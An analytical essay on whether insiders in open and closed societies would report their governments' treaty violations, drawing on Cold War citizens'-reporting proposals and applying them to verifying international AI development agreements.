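# Cross-national differences in willingness to report government wrongdoing

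## What counts as reporting one's own government

In insider reporting, a person who learns through their work that their own government is breaking the law, deceiving its public or violating a treaty tells someone able to act on it. People's stated willingness to do this varies by country, as do the penalties for doing it. Organizational psychologists have studied the subject through surveys of employees, political scientists through polls on corruption, and arms control specialists, since the 1950s, by considering whether citizens would expose a secret weapons program. These researchers use the word "reporting" for several different acts, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

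### Four acts under one name

Workplace research mostly concerns people who report a colleague to a superior. In August 2001, for example, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the American energy company Enron, wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared an accounting scandal would bring the company down. Her memo concerned partnerships that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had set up. She did not write to the regulator or a newspaper, and the public learned of the memo only when congressional investigators released it the following January. An employee who reports to the head of the company has to believe that he will put things right, and that belief makes her less likely to report the problem outside the company.

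Reporting an official to the state is different, because the state may want the report. China's Communist Party runs a telephone line, 12388, on which citizens can accuse officials of corruption. Someone who uses it to denounce a county chief is asking the central leadership to discipline its agent, and may be entirely loyal to that leadership. Such a report is a sanctioned complaint, meaning one that the state invites through a channel it controls. Millions of people in a country could be willing to make sanctioned complaints even if hardly anyone there would expose something the leadership had ordered.

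Daniel Ellsberg reported his own government to the American public. He had worked on the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, and in 1971 he gave most of it to the *New York Times*. Although he was willing to risk life in prison to inform Americans, he withheld the four volumes on diplomatic negotiations from the newspapers because he did not want to disrupt peace talks.

Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish General Staff, reported his own government to a foreign one. He passed Warsaw Pact war plans to the CIA from the early 1970s until he fled in 1981, and a Polish military court later sentenced him to death in his absence. While passing the plans, he was a trusted and successful officer. A questionnaire about complaints to superiors would probably have placed him among the most compliant people on the staff. If he had complained regularly, he would have lost the access that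 made him useful to the CIA.

Anyone who publicly exposes their government's breach of a treaty with a rival also informs the rival, whatever they intend. In 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* printed an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft engineer, about military aviation that the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have. Kreiser wrote in German for German readers, but the Allied governments could read the article too. In 1931 Germany's highest court sentenced him and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. Polls that ask about bribery or a dishonest manager do not cover such cases.

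### Whistleblowers, defectors and channels

Whistleblowing here means insider reporting, through official channels or in public, by a person who stays in the country or organization concerned. Watkins and Ellsberg were both whistleblowers. Defection means leaving one's country for another state's protection, often with secret information. The distinction matters for both penalties and timing. A defector escapes most of what his government can do to him in person, but it can still punish the family he leaves behind. Kukliński supplied information for years before he defected, but many defectors tell what they know only after they have left, when it may be out of date.

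People can report wrongdoing through an internal channel, within the organization, or through an external one, to a regulator, the press or a foreign body. In either case they can give their name or remain anonymous. Two countries can have similar shares of people who would report wrongdoing but differ in the channel those people prefer. A survey that offers only one channel will record this as a difference in willingness to report.

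### Collectivism and power distance

Explanations of why countries differ often draw on two ideas from cross-cultural psychology, collectivism and power distance. Collectivism, the opposite of individualism, is a cultural orientation that puts the group's interests and loyalties above the individual's. Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequally shared and that superiors should not be challenged. Researchers usually predict that collectivism discourages people from exposing members of their own group, and that high power distance discourages them from accusing anyone above them. They usually test this with vignette studies, which describe an invented case of wrongdoing and ask respondents what they would do.

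The best-known measures come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, who published them in *Culture's Consequences* (1980). He had some 116,000 questionnaires that IBM had collected from its own staff around the world between 1967 and 1973. Because everyone worked for the same company, he could compare people in similar jobs and treat the differences that remained as national ones. His power distance index combines three answers:

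PDI = 135 − 25A + B − C

Here A is the average answer to how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). B is the percentage who describe their own boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and C is the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them. The constant 135 puts most countries' scores between 0 and 100. All else being equal, a country whose staff averaged 2 on the fear question would score 25 points higher than one whose staff averaged 3. Hofstede measured individualism with a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers vary together, of fourteen questions about what people want from a job. Countries scored high if staff cared most about personal time, freedom and challenge, and low if they cared most about training, physical conditions and the use of their skills.

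| Country | Individualism | Power distance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 40 |
| Israel | 54 | 13 |
| South Korea | 18 | 60 |
| China | 20 | 80 |

These scores are less reliable than they look. Hofstede had no IBM data from mainland China and estimated its scores later from other evidence, so the Chinese side of the comparison with the United States, the most important one here, rests on his judgement. The consultancy that now publishes the scores revised the individualism index in 2023 and puts the United States at 60 and China at 43, which shrinks the gap from 71 points to 17. South Korea was under authoritarian rule when IBM's staff there filled in their questionnaires, so fear of disagreeing with a manager may have had political as well as cultural causes. The scores are also country averages, as Hofstede himself insisted, and do not describe any particular engineer or official.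 None of the questions was about reporting wrongdoing, so it would take separate evidence to show that someone who values training over free time would not expose a secret program.

### What people say and what they do

Willingness to report is what people say they would do, which can differ greatly from what they actually do. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured this difference in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter in Amsterdam told students that an earlier run of a sensory deprivation study had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked them to write a statement urging others to join the study. A form for reporting the study to a research ethics committee lay in the next room. Of 149 students, 9.4 per cent reported the experimenter and 76.5 per cent wrote the statement. Of a separate group of 138 students who only heard the situation described, 64.5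 per cent predicted that they would report the experimenter and 3.6 per cent that they would comply.

Those students risked nothing worse than an awkward conversation. Surveys would still rank countries correctly if the gap between what people say they would do and what they do were the same size everywhere, but there is little reason to expect that when reporting leads to a lost job in one country and a long prison sentence in another. Nearly all the cross-national data measure willingness. Evidence on conduct comes mostly from cases that became public, so it omits insiders who kept quiet about programs that nobody discovered.

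### Why the comparison matters for AI

If two rival states agreed to limit the development of advanced AI, or at least to declare it, each would want to know whether the other was running a covert AI program, meaning AI development hidden in breach of such an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. States would have to check that the large-scale computing they declare to each other is what they claim, and that nothing large goes undeclared, either inside known data centers or in hidden ones. Whistleblower programs are among the six methods they examine, alongside devices built into or attached to AI chips, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They rate such programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because the result depends on how many people share the secret and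 how loyal they are. The loyalty of those people might differ between countries.

Hidden activity is harder for instruments to detect because they have to be installed somewhere. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a set size. He relies on tamper-evident records, chip inventories and access on request, and expects each side to fear that whatever reassures the other will also reveal secrets. Negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban offer a precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required such inspections. Daley also points out that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained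 and copied provides information but no warning. An insider could in principle report the run while it was still being planned, without a foreign inspector entering the building.

At the end of November 2026, the United States and China had published no agreement that binds either of them to limit or declare AI development. Their official talks had lapsed after a single round in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), and resumed only after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported an American proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. That same week, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI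 company Anthropic, urged the UN Security Council to go further and build systems for governments to verify each other's commitments.

The two presidents then met in Washington and agreed to a standing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American text has "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese has "AI". Neither passage mentions verification, and it was not among the aims that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out before the next summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists those aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents.

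At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement's standing is doubtful. It appears in no written statement released after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control over AI in general but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few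 results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A channel between governments carries only what each government chooses to tell the other, so insiders would have to report the rest. But no rule yet prohibits covert programs. An engineer in either country who told the other side about a secret training run today would be giving away a state or company secret, might be charged with espionage, and could not claim to be exposing a violation. Any agreement that relied on insiders would have to change that first.

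### The two views

People have long disagreed about whether it would then work. One view holds that insiders will expose a secret treaty violation in any country, because a large program needs many people, only one of them has to speak, and no government can be sure of the conscience of everyone it employs. The opposing view holds that relying on insiders favours closed societies, which have no free press, independent courts or legal opposition, and whose governments control contact with foreigners. An open society's violations would leak while its closed rival's stayed hidden, so the same clause would bind the open society much more tightly.

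The two sides disagree about evidence as much as about principle. Polls in which majorities say they would report a violation are strong evidence if people answer honestly and would act as they answer, but very weak evidence if people are afraid to answer truthfully. Where stated willingness is low, the cause might be a culture that changes slowly or a regime's penalties, which an agreement could in principle lift. China's large volume of complaints against officials could show that people are ready to report, or only that the state has learned to collect the reports it wants. Punishing relatives could deter even people who would accept the risk for themselves. Both sides can cite historical cases. People who had worked in the secret programs of closed states did expose some of them, though often after fleeing. Democracies have also given long prison sentences to citizens who publicly revealed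 secret weapons programs.

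## The view that insiders will report in every country

In the late 1950s, two Americans separately arrived at the idea that people who learned their government was breaking an arms control agreement could tell an international authority, according to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971). They were Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, who set out the idea in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). Melman called it inspection by the people, and later writers have called it citizens' reporting. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a RAND paper on the same approach, proposed to seek violations "in people, not in places".

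### Why one insider could be enough

Melman relied on people because objects were too easy to hide. Aerial photographs would not show missiles already in well-concealed positions, and a government could build guidance systems from components sold in any good radio shop. But it would still need many workers. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate a large country. At about $2 million a missile and $5 an hour for labour, each missile would take 400,000 hours of work, and the whole force would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years.

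With so many people involved, Melman argued, "defection by even one man" would reveal that the program existed. (By defection he meant breaking secrecy, whether or not the man left the country.) A government also had to conceal every stage of production at once, while the inspectors needed to discover only a few. Inspection could therefore work even if few people were willing to talk, and a government that knew such people might exist would have a reason not to cheat. Melman was encouraged by a 1958 poll in which at least half the respondents in each of six democracies said they would report, and he thought even half that number would be ample.

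Insider reporting was also attractive because it could give early warning. Satellites and seismographs detect weapons when a government tests or deploys them, but Portnoy pointed out that researchers and factory workers know about them years earlier. With their reports, other governments would have longer to respond, and the cheating government would gain less from its head start.

### Duties, test letters and a million dollars

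In most countries such a report would be a crime, so the proposals began by changing the law. Melman wanted the treaty to make reporting an explicit duty of every citizen. Bohn wanted each government to pass a law making it a crime to keep a violation secret from the international authority. A government's failure to publicise that law would also be a major violation. *Societal Verification*, by the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), reprints a clause that two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, drafted for a revised UN Charter. Under the clause, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report all such information" to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewards and for granting asylum to informants and their families, and no nation could penalise them, directly or indirectly.

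Anyone willing to report still had to get a message past the police. Melman suggested the ordinary post, because inspectors could test it. They would constantly mail letters and parcels to their own public address from all over the country, using envelopes whose ink, paper and glue would help show tampering. If test letters disappeared or arrived opened, the inspectors would know that someone was interfering with the mail. Bohn proposed telephone offices that could take anonymous calls despite wiretaps. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, wanted a small radio transmitter in every household.

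Leo Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, added a cash reward and the freedom to emigrate. Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, imagined the president telling Americans on television that any violation must be the work of over-zealous subordinates and that finding it would be a patriotic duty. Whoever disclosed a major violation would receive a million dollars, free of income tax, and could take the money and his family abroad. In Szilard's *The Voice of the Dolphins*, published the same year, the accused government pays the reward and gets a refund if the report proves false.

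If people believed the president, Szilard's speech would make the informant a loyal citizen answering his president's call, and his report would be close to a sanctioned complaint. Szilard doubted that a Soviet leader could make the same speech, because Soviet citizens would find it hard to imagine a subordinate agency acting against orders.

### The claim about autocracies

According to Portnoy, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and Bowen, another writer on arms control, argued that the Soviet Union's autocratic system would probably produce many more people willing to report wrongdoing than the West would. Portnoy gives this claim one sentence and does not explain it. Presumably a government that wrongs more of its people gives more of them a motive to report, but motive alone would not be enough if the government also made reporting more dangerous.

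Bowen, whom Portnoy quotes at length, argued that some researchers in any country feel they belong to a universal scientific community and owe little to worldly authority. A few of the more idealistic would be "weak links in any vast secret development effort", unless fear of punishment held them back or the state had picked them for fanatical patriotism. Bowen thought people picked that way were seldom very creative. Fear is a large exception, since a closed society can frighten its scientists more thoroughly than an open one.

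Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens would be less willing than others to report government wrongdoing, though he had no polls from the country. He cited its strong tradition of popular law enforcement, which included volunteer patrols and neighbourhood courts. But those institutions dealt with offences that the state wanted to punish, so they are evidence only that citizens were ready to make complaints the state approved of.

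The Soviet leadership at least said it was interested. When a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev in September 1960 whether he would turn the whole population into an inspection force, he replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. No such treaty was on offer, so the reply did not commit him to anything. Szilard raised the matter with him that October and held further private talks in Moscow in December. Szilard came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens to report, but he had reached no final conclusion on whether it could.

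Melman was more pessimistic. He thought a government that routinely terrorised its people might force them to keep quiet about a program they resented. If Soviet conditions did not change, he wrote, the inspectors there would have to do almost all the work themselves. He hoped that their presence and their repeated invitations to cooperate might slowly make cooperation possible. The idea's founders were less sure that it would work everywhere than the simple argument from numbers suggests.

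### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy reviewed the idea in a law journal while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. He wrote that it can work only if enough people are willing to report and have a secure, readily available channel to the authority. They must also be likely to learn of violations and recognise them, and the authority must be able to tell whether a report is true.

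He expected willingness to be the hardest to establish. He doubted that anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, if a hostile government opposed it. He thought a legal duty would do little either, because people whose government tells them both to report and to keep secrets will usually do nothing. He put more trust in persuading them that the treaty served their country and their own survival. He preferred Melman's test letters as the channel, which intruded least on national sovereignty.

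The number of people who would know of a violation depended on what the treaty banned. If the two powers had agreed to keep their existing missile forces, more than 1,500 launchers each, neither could have built enough extra weapons to upset the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. Under a complete ban, a small group of scientists and politicians could have assembled three or four warheads in suitcases. Even in a large program, a worker who machines one part may not know what it is for. Bowen had noted that the German V-2, a relatively simple rocket, had over 80,000 parts. But Portnoy doubted that everyone who made such parts would understand the whole, particularly in a state that told even high officials only what they needed to know. He wanted the authority to advertise telltale materials and processes in technical journals.

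False reports were the opposite problem, since mistaken citizens might send them in good faith and a cheating government might send them in bulk to wear the inspectors out. Portnoy was reassured by the record of the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953, rejected about 95 per cent without involving the governments concerned, and sent only about 18 cases on for a decision. For arms control, he suggested passing each report to the rival power, which could compare it with its own satellite pictures and intelligence and confront the accused government only if it remained suspicious. Because the rival might then demand inspections that looked like spying, he advised using citizens' reports at first only to supplement other methods.

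The idea had dropped out of serious discussion by then. Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and spent much of his later life campaigning for disarmament, revived it after the Cold War for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. He wanted national law to make reporting both a right and a duty, and he wanted scientists to keep registers of their colleagues so that people would notice if a physicist changed jobs or stopped publishing. He acknowledged the general view that the system would fail in a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but replied that Iraq would face sanctions if it refused to join the treaty, and if it joined, it would have to admit monitoring offices where its people could report. Only a few genuine reports would be needed. He did not discuss the possibility that Iraq would join and then watch who entered the offices. He was wary of rewards because they might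 attract liars, and he would have disregarded anonymous reports.

### Versions for AI agreements

Recent writers on AI agreements have kept the principle but mostly favour both anonymity and rewards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective", partly because staff can give evidence on many kinds of claim, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) repeats the deterrence argument that a state gains by breaking an agreement its rivals keep, but is less tempted to do so the more likely it is to be caught. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends legal protection, payment for verified information and secure anonymous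 channels. It warns that a determined state might physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting anyone, and suggests regular interviews in person. Bowen had proposed similar interviews with leading Soviet scientists in 1963.

Baker and colleagues describe how such meetings could run. Encrypted messages offer little protection to an engineer whose employer has compromised her computer or put a camera behind her desk. The agreement would oblige the inspected state to send relevant employees, at intervals, to a nearby building that the verifier physically secures. All of these employees would attend, and every visit would last equally long, so neither attendance nor the length of a visit would reveal who had reported something. Companies with around 100,000 employees could send only the most relevant ones. To detect impostors, the verifier would check the list of names against publications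 and social media, and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required. Any impostor could also tell the verifier about the deception.

Inside the building, the employee could read what her employer had declared about her own work and say whether it was true. This partly meets Portnoy's condition about knowledge, because she might recognise a false declaration without knowing about the secret program behind it. Representatives of both sides would supervise her, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint used to confirm that she had seen the same declaration as everyone else.

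The two governments would agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe a suspected violation but not hand over models, data or code, and they could tell their own government if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. Successful whistleblowers might receive money or asylum. To discourage invented allegations, the verifier could pay only for those it had confirmed independently. Baker and colleagues remain unsure that the scheme would work against a loyal team.

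The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people, has drafted a treaty that relies more on legal protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including employees, officials and suppliers. It would also protect relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. The treaty would bar governments from dismissing, prosecuting, imprisoning or confining any of them, and would void confidentiality agreements that prevent disclosure. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents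 and arrange safe transit.

A credible report could then lead to an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would first have to agree by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, which appears to let either government block an inspection of itself. The draft also cannot stop a state that has already decided to break the treaty from breaking the article on whistleblowers too, since arresting one engineer would be a small additional offence if it kept the larger one secret.

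Research without large computers might leave few other traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that such research needs relatively few chips, which makes it harder to detect than earlier weapons programs. The paper suggests anonymous channels, asylum for families, and a public declaration by world leaders that covert AI development is a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. Like Szilard's television address, the declaration would tell staff in advance that loyalty to their country did not require silence.

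### The arithmetic of a single report

Melman's claim that one person is enough has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each reports it with probability p. Each then stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If one person in 200 would report a violation, a secret project of that size would have about a 76% chance of producing at least one report. If only one in 2,000 would, the chance falls to about 13%. Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often people in a secret AI program would report it.

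| People who know (n) | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | p = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 35% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 287 (all its listed contributors) | 76% | 13% | 1% |
| 1,254 (Google's Gemini models) | over 99% | 47% | 6% |
| 40,000 (Melman's missile force) | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The last row generously counts each of Melman's person-years as one person and assumes that all of them knew what they were building. Even so, it shows why the argument was more convincing for missiles. Exposure is likely with 40,000 insiders even if only one in 20,000 would speak, but with a few hundred it depends on the share who would speak, which nobody knows.

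The lists of contributors leave out many possible reporters. Baker and colleagues add builders, chip suppliers, maintenance workers and accountants, some of whom would notice an undeclared data center. However, a state could restrict the work to a small, vetted team, and AI systems that write code and run experiments may reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers and data center staff. They also suggest that governments could require automated engineers to report violations themselves. A cheating state would have to remove that behavior, and the people who removed it could also report the state.

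The assumption that insiders act independently matters as much as the size of the team. Colleagues share a security service, a set of laws and often a view of the rival country. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting in half of all countries, and the state has made reporting impossible in the other half, the average is still 0.5%. But a project of 287 people would come to light 94% of the time in the first group and never in the second. That is 47% of the time overall, compared with 76% if every insider had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting. An agreement between one country of each kind would effectively bind only the first. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people for some fifteen years before a senior scientist fled and described it, which suggests that a large staff does not by itself ensure prompt exposure.

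Portnoy's other conditions reduce p further. If half of the willing insiders understood what they were working on, and half of those could get a message out, p would fall from 0.5% to 0.125%, and the chance of a report from 287 people would fall from 76% to about 30%. Routine visits and public lists of warning signs are meant to raise those two fractions, and they could work even if nobody became braver.

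Szilard proposed a test of how well a population would expose hidden weapons. The American government would deliberately hide some permitted bombs and rockets, each in the care of a committee of three to seven people. Committee members could lie, cheat and threaten to keep the location secret, and would earn double their salary for as long as they succeeded. The government would deposit a sealed description of each hiding place with an international commission, mixed with envelopes of blank paper. Citizens would earn a substantial reward for each find. Other countries could open a random sample of envelopes from time to time and estimate how long a hidden bomb stayed hidden. Szilard reasoned that citizens would expose illegal bombs just as quickly, because they could not tell them from the bombs in the game. That follows only if the government uses no harsher means to protect its real secrets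 than it allows the committees to use.

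## The view that insider reporting favours closed societies

A closed society can use much harsher means than Szilard's committees. It can open its engineers' letters, choose which foreigners they meet, and imprison them without having to persuade an independent court. A clause inviting insiders to report might therefore restrain only the open side. Sceptics raised several of these reasons in the 1960s.

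### Why insiders might stay silent

An insider first has to know that something is wrong. Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation at the nuclear test ban talks, wrote that restrictions on information pervaded the Soviet system, as Portnoy notes. Melman added that the US Census Bureau and trade directories gave detailed information about American factories, while the Soviet Union published nothing comparable. A Soviet machinist with an unusual order would have had little to compare it with. But Melman also thought it common for American workers not to know what their product was for, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied heavily on such ignorance.

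Alexander Dallin, a historian of the Soviet Union, objected that those who did understand might be too frightened to speak. Both superpowers had laws that severely punished the disclosure of security information. A treaty could have required both to amend these laws, but Portnoy acknowledged that people would still fear informal punishment. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party was involved in everyday life, and its internal discipline took precedence over the law. Melman went further, conceding that under governments that rule by terror, "no ideology possesses independent force". If he was right, teaching people that the treaty protected mankind would do little good where reports were most needed.

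An informant also needs someone with the power to act. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent for AI agreements. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, shared $83 million. The agency could pay them because it had the power to penalise a powerful bank. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, describes truly independent regulators as unrealistic there. It cites the nuclear industry as a somewhat encouraging example, in which international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies inside Party-led ministries. But those inspectors visit civil facilities that China has offered for inspection, which is much easier for a government to accept than complaints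 about its secret programs.

The remaining possibility is for insiders to report to foreigners. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing among the methods a state can use without its rival's consent, but the regular interviews they suggest would require that consent. Baker and colleagues similarly say that whistleblowers might come forward without a formal program, but that regular meetings in person would be harder to arrange. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, but their description assumes reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and a closed society would try to prevent such channels.

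A government has fewer ways to hide a violation in an open society. Even Portnoy relied on this when he proposed citizens' reports as a supplement to a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. He expected congressional debates, budget requests, procurement contracts and the press to reveal any American deployment, so he treated the openness of American society as the main assurance that the United States would comply. For Soviet compliance, he relied mainly on a ban on missile tests, which instruments could check from abroad. Citizens' reports would have added to both assurances.

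Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the wider form of this argument to China. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect Americans to more or less obey an AI treaty because of the rule of law, and the Communist Party to ensure that the treaty is not obeyed in China. They do not discuss whistleblowers, and more informants would not have helped in one of their historical examples, because the Allies already knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it.

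Their claim that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during Soviet arms control is also too strong. In 1975 the CIA found 11 grams of shellfish toxin in its own stores, five years after President Nixon had ordered such stocks destroyed. A Senate committee then held public hearings on the find. American officials were able to disobey a disarmament order for years, but the breach became public through institutions the Soviet Union did not have.

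### What unequal exposure does to incentives

Suppose a government gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if an insider exposes it. If the chance of exposure is D, cheating is worth on average

(1 − D) × 1 − D × 1 = 1 − 2D

In the earlier example, 287 people work on a secret project and each decides independently whether to report it. If one in 200 would report it, D is 76% and cheating is worth −0.52. If only one in 2,000 would, D is 13% and cheating is worth +0.74. Under the same treaty, a government that cared only about these payoffs would comply in the first case and cheat in the second. Cheating stops being worthwhile when D reaches 50%, which requires about one willing insider in 415.

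Heavier penalties could make up for a low chance of exposure, but at 13% the loss would have to be almost seven times the gain to deter cheating. The gain might also be larger than the loss. If a secret lead in AI were worth 3 and the loss from exposure were still 1, cheating would be worthwhile for any D below 75%, so the first government's 76% would barely deter it.

Silence from insiders would also mean different things in the two countries. Suppose each government thinks its rival is as likely to be cheating as not, and then hears nothing from the rival's insiders. If insiders in the open society would have exposed a violation 76% of the time, their silence lowers the probability of cheating to 19%. If insiders in the closed society would have done so 13% of the time, their silence lowers it only to 47%, so the open society would learn almost nothing. An open society that found this silence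 as reassuring as silence from its own insiders would be worse off than if it had no channel at all. That is a particular danger for treaties that rely heavily on informants. *Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls them "a key source of information" for the agency it would create.

### Khrushchev's promise and Rotblat's dilemma

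Khrushchev publicly accepted the idea in September 1960, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. "I accept all that was set forth by the distinguished scientist here," he said, solemnly giving this assurance on behalf of the Soviet government. According to Portnoy, Dallin and the political scientist James Dougherty had made the criticism that a closed society would find the idea especially hard to accept. Taken literally, Khrushchev's statement contradicts that criticism.

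No treaty was on offer, so he could make the promise without having to keep it, and the exchange that Portnoy reprints does not mention how reports would leave the country or whether Soviet secrecy laws would change. His position in the 1963 test ban talks, four inspections a year short of what Washington wanted, is better evidence of what he would have allowed. Daley interprets both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. A leader who would not concede four more visits a year is unlikely to have let more than 200 million citizens write freely to an international agency. Portnoy thought governments might be more willing to accept the plan if messages travelled only outwards and they could veto anything the agency told their people. He concluded that proposing the plan might be the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond,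 but politicians largely ignored it, so their response remained unknown.

Rotblat asked whether a closed state could withstand the consequences of staying outside a treaty, rather than what it would permit. He described Iraq's choice as one between sanctions outside the treaty and monitoring offices inside it. That choice is hard for a country that others can isolate, but much easier for China or the United States, either of which could bargain over where the offices stood and who might enter them. The threat of sanctions is also weaker if a country will be penalised whether or not it signs. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them without any treaty. If that happened, China would lose little more by refusing to sign one.

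Rotblat partly agreed with the sceptics. He believed that societal verification could ensure the detection of any secret program in an open democracy, but that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant elsewhere. He still expected many scientists in undemocratic countries to report secret programs, particularly if the law required it. Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on a secret project may report it because they fear the AI it could produce, a motive that might hold under any government. They also caution that paying these people may look like bribing them to betray their country.

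In response to the fear of punishment, Portnoy argued that a government that suppressed informants would give itself away, and that the international authority could make spot checks. This might reveal that letters were being intercepted, but if an engineer was too frightened to write, there would be no missing letter to detect.

### Loyalty in an open community

Public support, as well as fear, can keep insiders quiet. Melman studied the Jewish underground army in Palestine under British rule, which made small arms in secret workshops, some with over a hundred workers, and smuggled in heavier weapons. The British had experienced inspectors and could search houses under curfew, but they found no more than one per cent of the arms. The underground's leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven informer in their organisation. These figures come from people who had an interest in telling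 a success story, but the arms did reach the army. Melman attributed the silence to strong public support for the army.

Insiders in an open society that felt threatened by a rival might show the same loyalty, and would then report less often than the sceptics assume. A closed government that its people disliked could not count on that loyalty and would have to rely on fear instead.

### Where an extra report is worth most

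The sceptics' argument also has a weakness. If an open society's violations would surface anyway, a channel for insiders to report them adds little to the existing restraint on that society. The channel could add more in a closed society, about which foreigners have few other sources of information.

Let S be the chance that all other sources together expose a violation: the press, parliament, satellites and spies. If insiders act independently of those sources, the total chance of exposure is

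1 − (1 − S)(1 − D)

Suppose that S is 90% in the open society and 30% in the closed one. These figures are invented, like those for willing insiders.

| | Open society | Closed society |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by other sources (S) | 90% | 30% |
| Exposure by insiders (D) | 76% | 13% |
| Exposure by either | 98% | 39% |
| Value of cheating without the channel | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Value of cheating with the channel | −0.95 | +0.22 |

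The channel raises the chance of exposure by about nine percentage points in the closed society and by fewer than eight in the open one, even though insiders in the closed society are ten times less willing to speak. It therefore narrows the gap slightly. But the closed society would still benefit from cheating unless D reached about 29%, or roughly one willing insider in 850. If D fell below about 11%, the channel would add more to exposure in the open society, as the sceptics fear. Both sides can therefore be partly right, because the channel may be most useful in the closed society and still fail to deter it from cheating.

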